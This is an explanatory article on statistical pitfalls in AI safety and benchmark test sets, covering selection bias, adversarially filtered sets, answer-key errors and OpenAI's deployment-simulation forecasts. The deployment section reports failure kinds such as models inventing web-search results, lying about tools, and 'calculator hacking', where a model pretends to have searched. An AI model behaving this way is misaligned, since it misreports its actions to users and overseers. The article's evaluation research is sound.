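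The best evidence that content also matters is that some detectors reverse order between academic datasets and HateDay. On academic datasets in Spanish, the downloadable model RoBERTuito scored 72.6% and Perspective scored 50.9%. On HateDay, RoBERTuito scored 8.2% and Perspective scored 34.1%. Both detectors ranked the same posts in each test, so a change in prevalence could reverse their order only if one was better at the very top of the ranking and the other was better further down. It seems more likely that RoBERTuito had learned the particular kinds of hate in the academic datasets, perhaps from some of the same posts.

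### The filters behind HateDay

HateDay is also a filtered dataset. It includes only languages that already had an academic hate speech dataset, which excludes Japanese, the language of about a fifth of original tweets. The eight included languages account for about 54% of original tweets. The country samples include only users whose profiles gave a location that software could identify. The dataset also leaves out retweets, so its prevalence figures measure how much hate speech people wrote rather than how much they saw.

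The average of 0.7% also gives each of the 12 samples equal weight, so it is not the prevalence on Twitter as a whole. The tweets come from a single day, which may have been unusual, and Twitter may have removed a few in the ten minutes before the collectors saved them. Some results are imprecise even with 20,000 tweets per sample. The Kenyan sample contained only 31 hateful tweets, so the margin of error on its score of 9.1% is about 6 points.

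The detectors were those available in August 2024, and the general-purpose language models each had only 8 billion parameters. Larger or newer models might do better.

### Results from 2026

In a follow-up study, *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) expanded the sample to 540,000 tweets from the same day and added a much stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 achieved high recall only with very low precision, and none of the other detectors achieved both high precision and high recall at any threshold. These results don't settle what the best models can do now, because OpenAI has since released stronger ones and the researchers gave GPT-5.1 no examples to learn from.

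In this study, only 0.29% of tweets were hateful, on average across the languages. The researchers used Twitter's policy on hateful conduct, while HateDay used a broader definition that included attacks on political groups. This probably explains much of the difference. A narrower definition lowers a detector's precision if the detector still flags the same posts.

The detectors classified tweets poorly but ranked them well. About half of the hateful tweets were in the highest-scoring 3.2%, where about one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 345 in a random sample. This ranking is a great help to moderators, but a test set drawn only from the highest-scoring tweets would leave out the other half of the hateful tweets.

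Bluesky is a social network that publishes its moderators' labels. In *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026) checked 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and agreed with 83.7% of the labels. They had chosen roughly equal numbers of posts for each of nine labels. Weighting the results by how often Bluesky used each label in 2025 raises the precision to about 95%, because most of the labels were for pornography and the researchers agreed with all of those they checked.

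They also read 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled 6 of the 27, a recall of 22%. With only 27 harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be from 11% to 41%.

The harmful posts that Bluesky missed were mostly of a different kind from those it labelled. Its software labels sexual and graphic pictures within seconds, but its moderators apply labels such as "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" largely by hand, usually after someone reports a post. These labels made up about 4% of the labels Bluesky applied to posts in 2025. In the random sample, 17 of the 27 harmful posts belonged under them, and Bluesky had labelled none of the 17. A test set drawn from Bluesky's labelled posts would be about 90% pornographic or sexual content and would contain very little of the hostility that made up much of the harm in the random sample.

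Singh and colleagues also looked at why the software missed harmful pictures. They took 336 labelled posts and found the most similar unlabelled post for each. Of these unlabelled posts, they identified 36 as harmful. In 22 cases, the picture's score was below Bluesky's threshold for a label, and a lower threshold would catch some of these. In the other 14, the picture scored highly in a category that Bluesky's rules ignore, so lowering the threshold wouldn't catch them.

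### Searching chat logs with a moderation classifier

When a company builds a safety test set by running a moderation classifier over its chat log, the result depends heavily on which classifier it uses. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (2026) compared three moderation models on the same 258 therapy conversations. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28% of the material, OpenAI's model 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%. About nine in ten of Llama Guard's flags were for "specialized advice", a category that covers medical, legal and financial guidance. A search with Llama Guard would therefore return mostly ordinary advice from therapists.

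Moderation classifiers also miss many harmful items. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared such systems on existing benchmarks and found that Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. One of the language models in the comparison let through a statement, containing no slur, that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools. The miss rates are for the benchmarks' mix of harm, so they could be higher or lower in a company's own log.

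A test set full of harmful items can still be useful if its makers describe it correctly. *Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (2026) uses 1,250 conversations with a deliberately high share of harmful content to compare ways of filtering a chatbot's inputs and replies. It warns that the resulting rates are not estimates of how often harm occurs in production.

Using the set to measure recall causes a more serious problem. In our invented company's log, the classifier flagged 8,000 of the 10,000 harmful requests. Suppose the company uses those 8,000 to decide whether to switch to a new classifier. The new one catches 7,000 of them, along with 1,900 of the 2,000 that the old one missed.

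| | Recall on the 8,000 requests | Recall on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 100% | 80% |
| New classifier | 87.5% | 89% |

The new classifier is better, but it looks worse on this test set because the set contains only requests that the old classifier caught. The old classifier therefore gets a perfect score, and labelling more of its results would not change that.

Pooling would correct most of the error here. If the company ran both classifiers over the log and labelled everything that either one flagged, it would find 9,900 harmful requests. On those requests, the old classifier's recall is 81% and the new one's is 90%, each close to its true value. This works only because the new classifier catches nearly everything the old one misses. Two classifiers trained on similar data would probably miss many of the same requests, so pooling their results would add little.

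The test set can also make the chatbot look safer than it is. If the company used the old classifier to choose examples for safety training, the chatbot will have been trained mostly on requests that the classifier detects. Suppose it gives unacceptable replies to 2% of the 8,000 harmful requests in the test set and to 15% of the 2,000 missing from it. The company would report a failure rate of 2% on harmful requests, when the rate over all 10,000 is 4.6%.

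## Test sets made of items that models get wrong

The searches in the previous section chose items for their content, but developers also run one or more models on a collection and keep the items that the models get wrong. This is called *adversarial selection*. Because it selects items by outcome, restoring each type of item to its true share does not undo it.

Developers build test sets from items that models get wrong because good models pass nearly everything on older tests. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Humanity's Last Exam*, note that leading models scored over 90% on MMLU, a once-difficult test of academic knowledge. Suppose model A passes 970 of 1,000 items and model B passes 980. Both pass the same 960, and of the other 40, A passes 10 and B passes 20. The gap is 1 percentage point on the full test and 25 points on the 40 items. Dropping the 960 makes the next model much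 cheaper to test and shows the developer what kind of item to collect more of, though it adds no information about A and B.

### Filtering an old test or writing a new one

One way to get such a set is to filter an existing test. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied a filtering method called AFLite, which they adapted for test items:

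1. The developer picks a filtering model, trains it briefly on the task, and uses it to turn every item into a list of numbers.
2. The developer trains many simple classifiers on these lists, each on a different random part of the training data.
3. Each classifier predicts the answer to every test item. If a large enough share of them get an item right, the developer drops it as easy.
4. The developer also drops the easiest training items and repeats the process until a round finds few left to drop.

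With most filtering models, the first round alone removed more than half of the test.

The other way is to write new items and keep those that models get wrong. The best-known example is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists wrote questions. Models tried to answer each question before it could be submitted, four for questions with pictures and six for the rest. All of them had to fail if the question needed an exact answer, but one could succeed if it was multiple choice, to allow for a lucky guess. Phan and colleagues logged over 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions for human review.

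### Regression to the mean

A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it fails some items by chance. If a developer keeps only the items the model failed, the set includes these unlucky failures but leaves out the items it passed by luck. On a second attempt, the same model gets some of the kept items right, and its score rises. Statisticians call this *regression to the mean*.

Suppose a model passes 700 of 1,000 items and the developer keeps the 300 it failed. The model's score on those 300 is 0% by construction. Its score on a second attempt at them depends on how it scored 70% on the first.

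| The model's chance of solving each item | Expected failures kept | Expected score on a second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 300 | 70% |
| 90% on 600 items, 40% on the other 400 | 300 | 50% |
| 100% on 700 items, 0% on the other 300 | 300 | 0% |

If p is the model's chance of solving an item, its expected score on a second attempt at the items it failed is E[p(1 − p)] / E[1 − p]. In the middle row, the model fails 60 of the easier items and 240 of the harder ones. On the second attempt it should solve, on average, 54 of those easier items and 96 of the harder ones, or 150 of the 300.

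Comparing a new model with the old one on such a set can make the new model look better when it isn't. In the first row, a new model exactly as good as the old one would score 70% on a set where the old one's recorded score is 0%. Our chatbot company could make this mistake with any collection of conversations in which an earlier model misbehaved. OpenAI builds its Challenging Prompts from such conversations.

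HLE shows a small effect of this kind. When Phan and colleagues reran four of the filtering models on the finished set, the models scored between 2.7% (GPT-4o) and 8.0% (o1). The researchers attribute these scores to randomness in the models' answers and to guessing on multiple-choice questions. They kept the questions that the models got right, and they warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of progress. Since the models got so few right the second time, most of their failures must have been stable, much closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

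### The ImageNet replication

Regression to the mean can also distort a dataset when the noisy measurement comes from people. A clear case is ImageNetV2, a re-creation of ImageNet's test set that Benjamin Recht and colleagues published in 2019. They tried to match the original's difficulty, but image recognition models were 11 to 14 percentage points less accurate on the new set. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that the matching itself caused most of the drop.

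Recht's team matched the new test set to ImageNet by the share of annotators who accepted a picture as an example of its class. About ten annotators judged each picture in a sample of ImageNet and in a large pool of new candidates from Flickr. If 40% of ImageNet's goldfish pictures had an acceptance rate between 60% and 80%, four of the ten new goldfish pictures came from the same range.

Ten annotators give only a rough estimate of a picture's true acceptance rate. ImageNet's makers had already removed the poor pictures, but the Flickr pool still contained many. So when eight of ten annotators accepted a picture, that estimate was more likely to be too high if the picture came from Flickr than if it came from ImageNet.

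Engstrom and colleagues compare this to matching two piles of coins. Suppose one pile holds trick coins that always land heads and the other holds 10,240 fair coins. If someone flips every coin ten times, about ten of the fair coins will land heads every time. These ten have the same record as the trick coins, so telling them apart requires flipping them again.

The researchers did the equivalent by asking 40 new annotators about each picture. In the original measurements, the average acceptance rate was 71% for ImageNet and 73% for the replica. In the new ones, it was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for the replica, so the replica went from 2 points ahead of ImageNet to 4.5 points behind.

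They then estimated how accurate the models would be on the replica if its true acceptance rates matched ImageNet's. For the models they tested, the original drop was 11.7 points (±1.0). Reweighting the replica by the new acceptance rates cut it to 5.7. Rates measured with 40 annotators are still somewhat noisy, and a standard correction for that noise brought the drop to 4.6. Their final estimate, which models the distribution of the true rates, is 3.6 points (±1.5). By that estimate, about 70% of the drop came from the matching.

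The final figure depends on the statistical model, but more than half of the drop disappeared before any modelling. The new annotators were better screened, which probably explains why both rates rose. To rule out an effect of this screening, the researchers returned to the original annotations, matched pictures using five annotators and checked the result with the others. The first five overstated the chosen pictures' acceptance rate by 2 to 3 points. Matching with five annotators instead of ten also widened the accuracy gap from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is the cause.

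### Rankings that depend on the filtering model

A second attempt removes the effect of luck, but not the effect of a model's particular weaknesses. Suppose models A and B each fail 100 of 1,000 items, with no change between attempts, and 60 of those items are common to both. A scores 0% and B scores 40% on the set of A's failures, and these scores are reversed on the set of B's failures. Both models score 90% on the full test, but whichever one is used to filter the items looks worse on the filtered set.

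Phang and colleagues tested this with 18 language models and four tasks. Two tasks required judging whether one sentence follows from another, and two were multiple-choice tests of common sense. The researchers filtered each test with each model in turn, then scored all 18 models on every filtered version.

Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for nearly every model tested. On MNLI, one of the sentence tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%. Guessing among the three possible answers would give 33%.

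The order of the models also changed from one filter to the next. Some of this change is noise, because on the two sentence tasks a strong filter left all the scores between about 35% and 45%, so a few items could move a model several places. On the common-sense tasks, where scores stayed further apart, better models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

When Phang and colleagues filtered a test with a given model and then scored a separately trained copy of it, the copy usually ranked several places lower than it did on the full test, and never higher. The two copies shared only the base model they started from, so the failures must have come partly from that base and not just from chance.

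Tests that people write against a model show signs of the same bias. For the second and third rounds of ANLI, another sentence task, people wrote items to defeat a model called RoBERTa-Large. Most other models did no better than guessing on these rounds, but RoBERTa-Large did markedly worse. A model with no ability would score at chance, so a lower score suggests that the set is full of items chosen for that model's particular mistakes. This part of the evidence is thin because Phang and colleagues could compare only two such filtering models. All 18 models were also small by current standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters.

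The models used to filter HLE's questions have no obvious disadvantage on it. Grok 2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which took no part in the filtering, scored 3.0% and 6.6%, within the range of the four models that did. Keeping only questions that every filtering model failed probably helped, because it removed those that only one model found hard. But nobody knows how these models would have compared on all the questions that people tried to submit, so the filtering models could still be at a disadvantage.

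### Faulty items collect among the failures

Five people had labelled each item in the sentence tasks, and the majority label became the official answer. Phang and colleagues also found that the stronger the filtering model, the less the labellers had agreed on the items that remained. They could not tell whether these items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled.

If an item's official answer is wrong, a model that gives the right answer fails it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 items have wrong official answers, and every model fails those 50 and the same 95 (10%) of the 950 sound items. A test set made of the items that every model fails then contains 145 items, of which 50 (34%) are faulty. A model that answered every item correctly would score only 66% on it.

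As models improve, faulty items make up more of the filtered set, until little else is left. The filter keeps every faulty item but only a tenth of the sound ones, which multiplies the odds that an item is faulty by ten. If the models failed only 1% of the sound items, the odds would be multiplied by a hundred, and 84% of the set would be faulty.

Recent audits found many faulty items in three prominent benchmarks, but only one of the three consists of items chosen because models got them wrong.

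| Benchmark | How its makers chose the items | Items that auditors checked |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Engineers reviewed them for quality | 138 of 500, chosen because a model often failed them |
| FrontierMath | Mathematicians wrote and vetted them | The whole set |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Experts wrote them, and models had to fail them | Several samples, then the whole set |

### SWE-bench Verified

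SWE-bench Verified measures whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. A model's fix counts as correct only if it passes automatic tests that the model can't see. OpenAI built the benchmark in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound.

The selection on failure came later, in the audit. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

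In 35.5% of the 138 problems, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description left out. For example, one description covered a single fault, but its tests came from a fix for three faults. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

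The 59.4% is the share of flawed problems among those that o3 often failed, not in the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed problems are 16.4% of the 500, which is a minimum because the audit left out the other 362. Those problems may have a different kind of fault. The audit could find tests that reject good solutions because they make a model fail, but it would tend to miss tests that let bad solutions pass.

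If models could not solve the 82 problems, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit, leaving little room for improvement. But OpenAI also reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. On one of them, the model's reasoning included information from the software's release notes about a feature that the tests required but the description did not. OpenAI concluded that its models had been trained on some of the material, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

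### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organization Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) puts the final share of problems with errors at 42%. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch corrected 135 and removed 12.

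This rate covers the whole benchmark, so it can't be an effect of auditing only the failures. It was also no higher among the hardest problems (19 of 50) than among the rest (128 of 300). Epoch says expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, and doesn't mention requiring that models fail them. A benchmark can evidently have many errors just because its problems are hard to write and check. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which relays Epoch's posts, the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models much the same. That is plausible, since a wrong answer key lowers the score of every model that finds the right answer.

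### Humanity's Last Exam

HLE selected questions that models failed, and its review process was poorly suited to catching the faulty questions that this lets through. A question whose listed answer is wrong will almost always pass the model check. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts had involved a wrong listed answer and the models had failed all of them, 3,500 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 27%, would have been faulty. Contributors were competing for $500,000 in prizes, which gave them a strong incentive to keep any question that the models failed. Phan and colleagues explain that reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

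The research company FutureHouse audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that published research directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

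Phan and colleagues arrived at lower figures. They had experts check 300 questions, removed or revised questions with similar problems throughout the set, and then checked another 300. They estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the final answers. For a sample from biology, chemistry and health, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if they counted every answer that at least one expert disputed. They argue that one reviewer may not know the old paper or the unpublished experiment on which an answer rests. This probably explains much of the gap between their 18% and FutureHouse's 30%.

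The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers all 2,500 questions. The researchers accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143, and could not settle the other 689. They also looked for faults in the worked solutions, which don't affect a model's score, so not all of the 1,143 had wrong answers. Eight leading models gained 7 to 10 points on average on the revised benchmark, and 30 to 40 points on the questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. If each gain compares the same questions before and after revision, the questions with wrong wording or answers make up 18% to 33% of the total, in line with the smaller audits.

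Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops its own models, and they used models' answers as evidence when they looked for errors and wrote corrections. Human experts made the final decisions, but if a model's answer influenced them in doubtful cases, models' scores on the revised benchmark will be slightly too high.

Ríos attributes HLE's high error rate to its selection rule. The arithmetic makes this likely, but the audits do not prove it, and FrontierMath's 42% shows that difficulty alone could cause this many errors. Auditing some of the questions that HLE rejected because a model had answered them correctly would test the explanation directly. Their official answers are probably much more accurate, since at least one model reached the same answer independently.

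### When a set of failures is still useful

Developers can reply that they meant such a set only to show where models are weak, not to measure overall ability. This reply has good support, provided developers take some precautions. In Phang and colleagues' experiments, the filtered items were harder for nearly all the models, not just the one that did the filtering. The models used to filter HLE again failed more than nine in ten of its questions, and although some of those questions are faulty, most are not.

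The developer should score both the old model and the new one on fresh attempts, not on the attempts used for selection. If the old model gets 70% the second time and a new model gets 75%, the new model is ahead by 5 points, not 75. Repeated attempts also improve the selection. In the middle row of the earlier table, a fifth of the 300 failures were items that the model normally solves. If the developer kept only items that the model failed three times in a row, about 87 would remain, and fewer than one would be easy. The model would still solve 40% of them on a fourth attempt, so the score would still need a new measurement.

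Filtering with several models makes comparisons fairer, but mostly among those models. In the example with A and B, at least one of them fails 140 items, and each model passes 40 of those, or 29%. A third model, C, also fails 100 of the 1,000 items, but only 70 of its failures are in this set. It therefore scores 50% and looks much better than A and B, although all three score the same on the full test. Phang and colleagues recommend testing a wide range of models and not using the filtering model's own score to judge how hard a set is. Filtering with an old model also exaggerates its successor's progress, because the set contains all of the old model's failures and none of the items that only the new one fails. To find those items, the developer also has to test the new model on a sample of the items that the old one passed.

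Finally, experts need to check the answer keys, with enough time and more than one expert for each difficult item. Zhai and colleagues found that models' confidence was strongly associated with errors in the question or the official answer, so it makes sense to start with confident answers that contradict the key. But a developer who corrects only the items that models fail will miss the mistakes that raised the models' scores.

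Some items have no single right answer. For these, Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more human labels and testing whether a model can predict how people's answers split. A model that predicts that three in five people will say yes would then get credit if three in five do, instead of being scored on whether it matches the majority's answer.

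## Whether selected or public conversations predict a deployed model's failure rate

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives results for the Challenging Prompts, the adversarially selected set of real conversations in which the company's earlier models misbehaved. GPT-5.5 Instant gave a disallowed reply to 29.7% of the prompts about gore and 19.4% of those about sexual content. Like the main GPT-5.5 card, this card warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." The same sentence appears in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which OpenAI published four months later.

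In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which measured how often four successive models failed in real ChatGPT traffic. They then checked how well those rates could have been forecast from a uniform random sample of recent traffic, from the Challenging Prompts, and from WildChat, a public collection of chats. Their figures bear on how far failure rates on the Challenging Prompts are from those in ordinary use, and on whether a model that does worse on the prompts also does worse in ordinary use.

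### Selected failure rates and production failure rates

OpenAI sometimes adjusts the failure rate measured on selected prompts by a single factor. For a test of gender stereotypes in the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI chose more than 600 prompts that it considers ten times as difficult as ordinary traffic, then divided the result by 10 before reporting it.

No single divisor would convert failure rates on the Challenging Prompts into production rates. The table gives Williams and colleagues' figures for GPT-5.4, with production failures per 100,000 turns (a turn is one reply from the model). The last column gives the ratio of the two rates.

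| Kind of failure | Challenging Prompts | Production, per 100,000 turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | about 350 |
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | about 280 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | about 180 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
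| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

Sexual content was the most common of these failures in production, eight times as common as graphic violence. On the Challenging Prompts, GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on violence as on sexual content. It never failed the prompts about extremism or non-violent wrongdoing, although it failed in both categories in production.

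The ratio of the test-set failure rate to the production failure rate also changes from one model to the next. GPT-5 helped with requests involving violent crime ("violent wrongdoing") on 1.8% of the Challenging Prompts and in 35.2 of every 100,000 production turns, a ratio of about 50. GPT-5.1 did so on 4.1% of the prompts and in 19.7 of every 100,000 turns, a ratio of about 200. The failure rate more than doubled on the test set while it fell by 44% in production. Applying GPT-5's ratio to GPT-5.1 would have predicted about 80 failures per 100,000 turns, four times the actual rate.

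A new model can do better on most violent requests and worse on the few that earlier models failed, which would produce this pattern. Chance may also have contributed. In a set of 220 prompts, for example, five more failures would raise the rate from 1.8% to 4.1%.

### How deployment simulation works

Williams and colleagues' alternative is to let the new model answer a random sample of real messages before its release. They call this deployment simulation, and it has five steps:

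1. The developer draws user messages uniformly at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The developer settles on a grader (a language model with fixed instructions) for each kind of failure and runs it on the replies. The share of replies that fail is the forecast.
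5. After the release, the developer runs the same graders on the new model's real replies and compares the results with the forecast.

Suppose the sample includes the Lisbon woman's question about her mother's heart medicine. The new model receives her conversation up to that question and writes its own answer. Any earlier replies still come from the old model, and the simulation stops before she can react to the new answer. In preliminary experiments, the researchers found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns.

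Every eligible message has the same chance of selection, so the sampling doesn't favor failures. The forecast can still be wrong because of chance, because people's messages change after the release, or because the model behaves differently in the simulation. Longer conversations contribute more messages, so the forecasts are rates per turn, not per conversation or per user.

The study covers the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of failure. Eleven involve harmful replies, such as those that express hate or encourage emotional dependence. The others are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect, but fixed those for GPT-5.4 before looking at the production results.

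### Forecasting whether failures rise or fall

The simplest forecast is whether a kind of failure will become more or less common. The Challenging Prompts cover nine kinds of failure, and the study has three changes of model, which gives 27 comparisons. Williams and colleagues emphasize the 13 in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

| Change in the production rate | Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
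|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

For the larger changes, the uniform sample did much better. It got the violent-wrongdoing example right, with simulated failures falling from 26.1 to 14.3 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For smaller changes, neither method was much more accurate than a coin toss.

The gap of 12 to 7 comes from only five comparisons, two on violent wrongdoing and three on extremism. All four models scored 0% on the Challenging Prompts for extremism, and the researchers counted each tie as a wrong forecast. This is reasonable, because a test that every model passes can't reveal a rise in failures. But the ties show that the extremism prompts had become too easy, not that they predicted changes in the wrong direction. Without the extremism comparisons, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and the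 Challenging Prompts score 7 out of 10, which still favours the simulation but is weak evidence.

Sexual content rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, one of the larger changes, but both methods had predicted a fall.

### Forecasting the rates themselves

A simulated failure rate can serve directly as a forecast, but a failure rate on the Challenging Prompts needs converting first. For each kind of failure, the researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the rates for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2:

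log(production rate) = α × log(Challenging Prompts rate) + β

They then put GPT-5.4's Challenging Prompts rate into the formula. The converted forecast therefore depends on production rates for earlier models, which cannot be calculated from the selected set.

Three points are very few for fitting a line, and for at least two kinds of failure the line slopes downwards. Recomputing the line for sexual content from the published rates gives a negative slope (α) because, among the earlier models, the one that did best on the prompts had the highest production failure rate. GPT-5.4 then failed more of these prompts than GPT-5.2 had (6.7% against 3.9%), and its production failures also rose, from 88.7 to 110.2 per 100,000 turns. Because the slope was negative, the formula forecast a fall to 53.9, while the simulation forecast 92.1.

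The simulation's forecasts were closer to the production rate for six of the nine kinds of failure, and the conversion's were closer for harassment, self-harm and graphic violence. The conversion was least accurate where GPT-5.4 had passed every prompt. For non-violent wrongdoing, it forecast 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 11.4.

To test the overall difference, the researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed result. If a forecast gives a failure rate of p, and K of N production turns are failures, the score is:

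−(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)) / N

A lower score is better. They averaged this score over the kinds of failure and compared the simulation with two alternatives: the converted Challenging Prompts rates and the assumption that nothing would change from GPT-5.2. They registered this plan publicly in advance, but the forecasts went through three versions. In the table, a small p-value means that a result this favourable to the simulation would rarely arise by chance alone.

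| Version of the forecasts | p-value against Challenging Prompts | p-value against no change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026, before the release | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| April 2026, with a more realistic simulation, before anyone saw the production results | 0.006 | 0.20 |
| Final, with errors corrected after the researchers saw the results | 0.047 | 0.66 |

Both corrections counted against the researchers' own method. One fixed a programming error that had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts too weak. The other fixed a typo in GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts, which was 267.7 per 100,000 turns, not 74. Because Williams and colleagues made these changes after seeing the results, they warn against treating the final p-value of 0.047 as confirmation, even though it falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not convincingly beat either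 alternative.

### Simulation against assuming no change

The simulation did not pass the harder test, the comparison with "no change". The final p-value of 0.66 means that a result at least this favourable to the simulation would occur by chance about two times in three. The simulation came closer than "no change" for 11 of the 20 kinds of failure, but its average score was slightly worse.

A few common failures largely determine that average because the scoring formula gives more weight to errors on frequent failures. The simulation did much better than the no-change forecast on lying about tools and much worse on fabricated facts, and these results almost cancel out. Most of the remaining deficit comes from calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation forecast a drop from 11.0 cases per 100,000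 turns for GPT-5.2 to 1.7. The actual rate was 35.2, so the simulation's forecast was too low by a factor of 21, while the no-change forecast was too low by a factor of 3.

Williams and colleagues point out that many rates barely moved between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which makes a prediction of no change hard to beat. The simulation was closer than that prediction for 8 of the 11 kinds of failure whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and for 3 of the other 9.

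However, choosing the kinds of failure that changed a lot is selection on outcomes. A forecast of no change is by definition wrong by at least 1.5-fold on all of them and within 1.5-fold on the rest. A developer also can't tell before the release which group a failure belongs to. The larger changes matter most for a decision about release, so the 8 out of 11 result is useful, but it doesn't show that the simulation is the better forecast overall.

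The study's most impressive figure, a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of forecast and production rates, has a similar weakness. It covers 60 pairs of rates from all three changes of model, and some kinds of failure are more than 100 times as common as others. A range this wide raises the correlation, so any forecast that ranks the common failures above the rare ones will do well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes no change. The median error was about 1.5-fold for both.

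### Errors from the conversations and from the simulated environment

The simulation's largest errors could mean that GPT-5.2's conversations were a poor guide to GPT-5.4's. To test this, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 write new replies to conversations from its own release period. Because these conversations come from the right period, any difference between the failure rate on them and the production rate must come from differences between the simulated and real environments. The team then compared these results with GPT-5.4's replies to the older conversations to isolate the effect of using old messages.

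The environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error from using the older conversations would have been about 2.5-fold, compared with 21-fold in the actual forecast. The researchers suspect the main problem was that they generated the replies with different software from ChatGPT's. They say they have since fixed this.

This is the study's best evidence for uniform sampling, because it suggests that a random sample of one model's traffic represents the next model's traffic fairly well, at least between two similar versions of the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with major new abilities, since people would ask it for different things.

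Traffic also changes while a model is in use. The researchers found that failure rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although OpenAI also changed the models' standing instructions during those periods. They had sampled from a long period to make the sample robust, but now think the most recent weeks might have been better.

The environment is hardest to reproduce for AI agents, which read files, run programs and send requests to other systems. A developer can't let an untested model act on real systems, so Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the systems' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 sessions of OpenAI staff using the company's coding agent, Codex. They then gave a separate model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and asked it to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulation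 only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulating model a copy of the original code, the original session and examples of past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

OpenAI used the same method for GPT-6 Astra, with 54,218 coding tasks from its staff. Astra's actions led to 34 serious flags, compared with 73 for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI advises against reading this as a direct measure of safety for outside customers, because those customers use the agent differently. The tasks also don't represent everything the staff did, because a task was eligible only if it involved at least one tool and OpenAI could reconstruct the files.

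### Rare failures and failures that nobody has listed

A uniform sample contains rare failures only at their natural rate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its method at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. OpenAI therefore still uses selected test sets for rare and severe failures.

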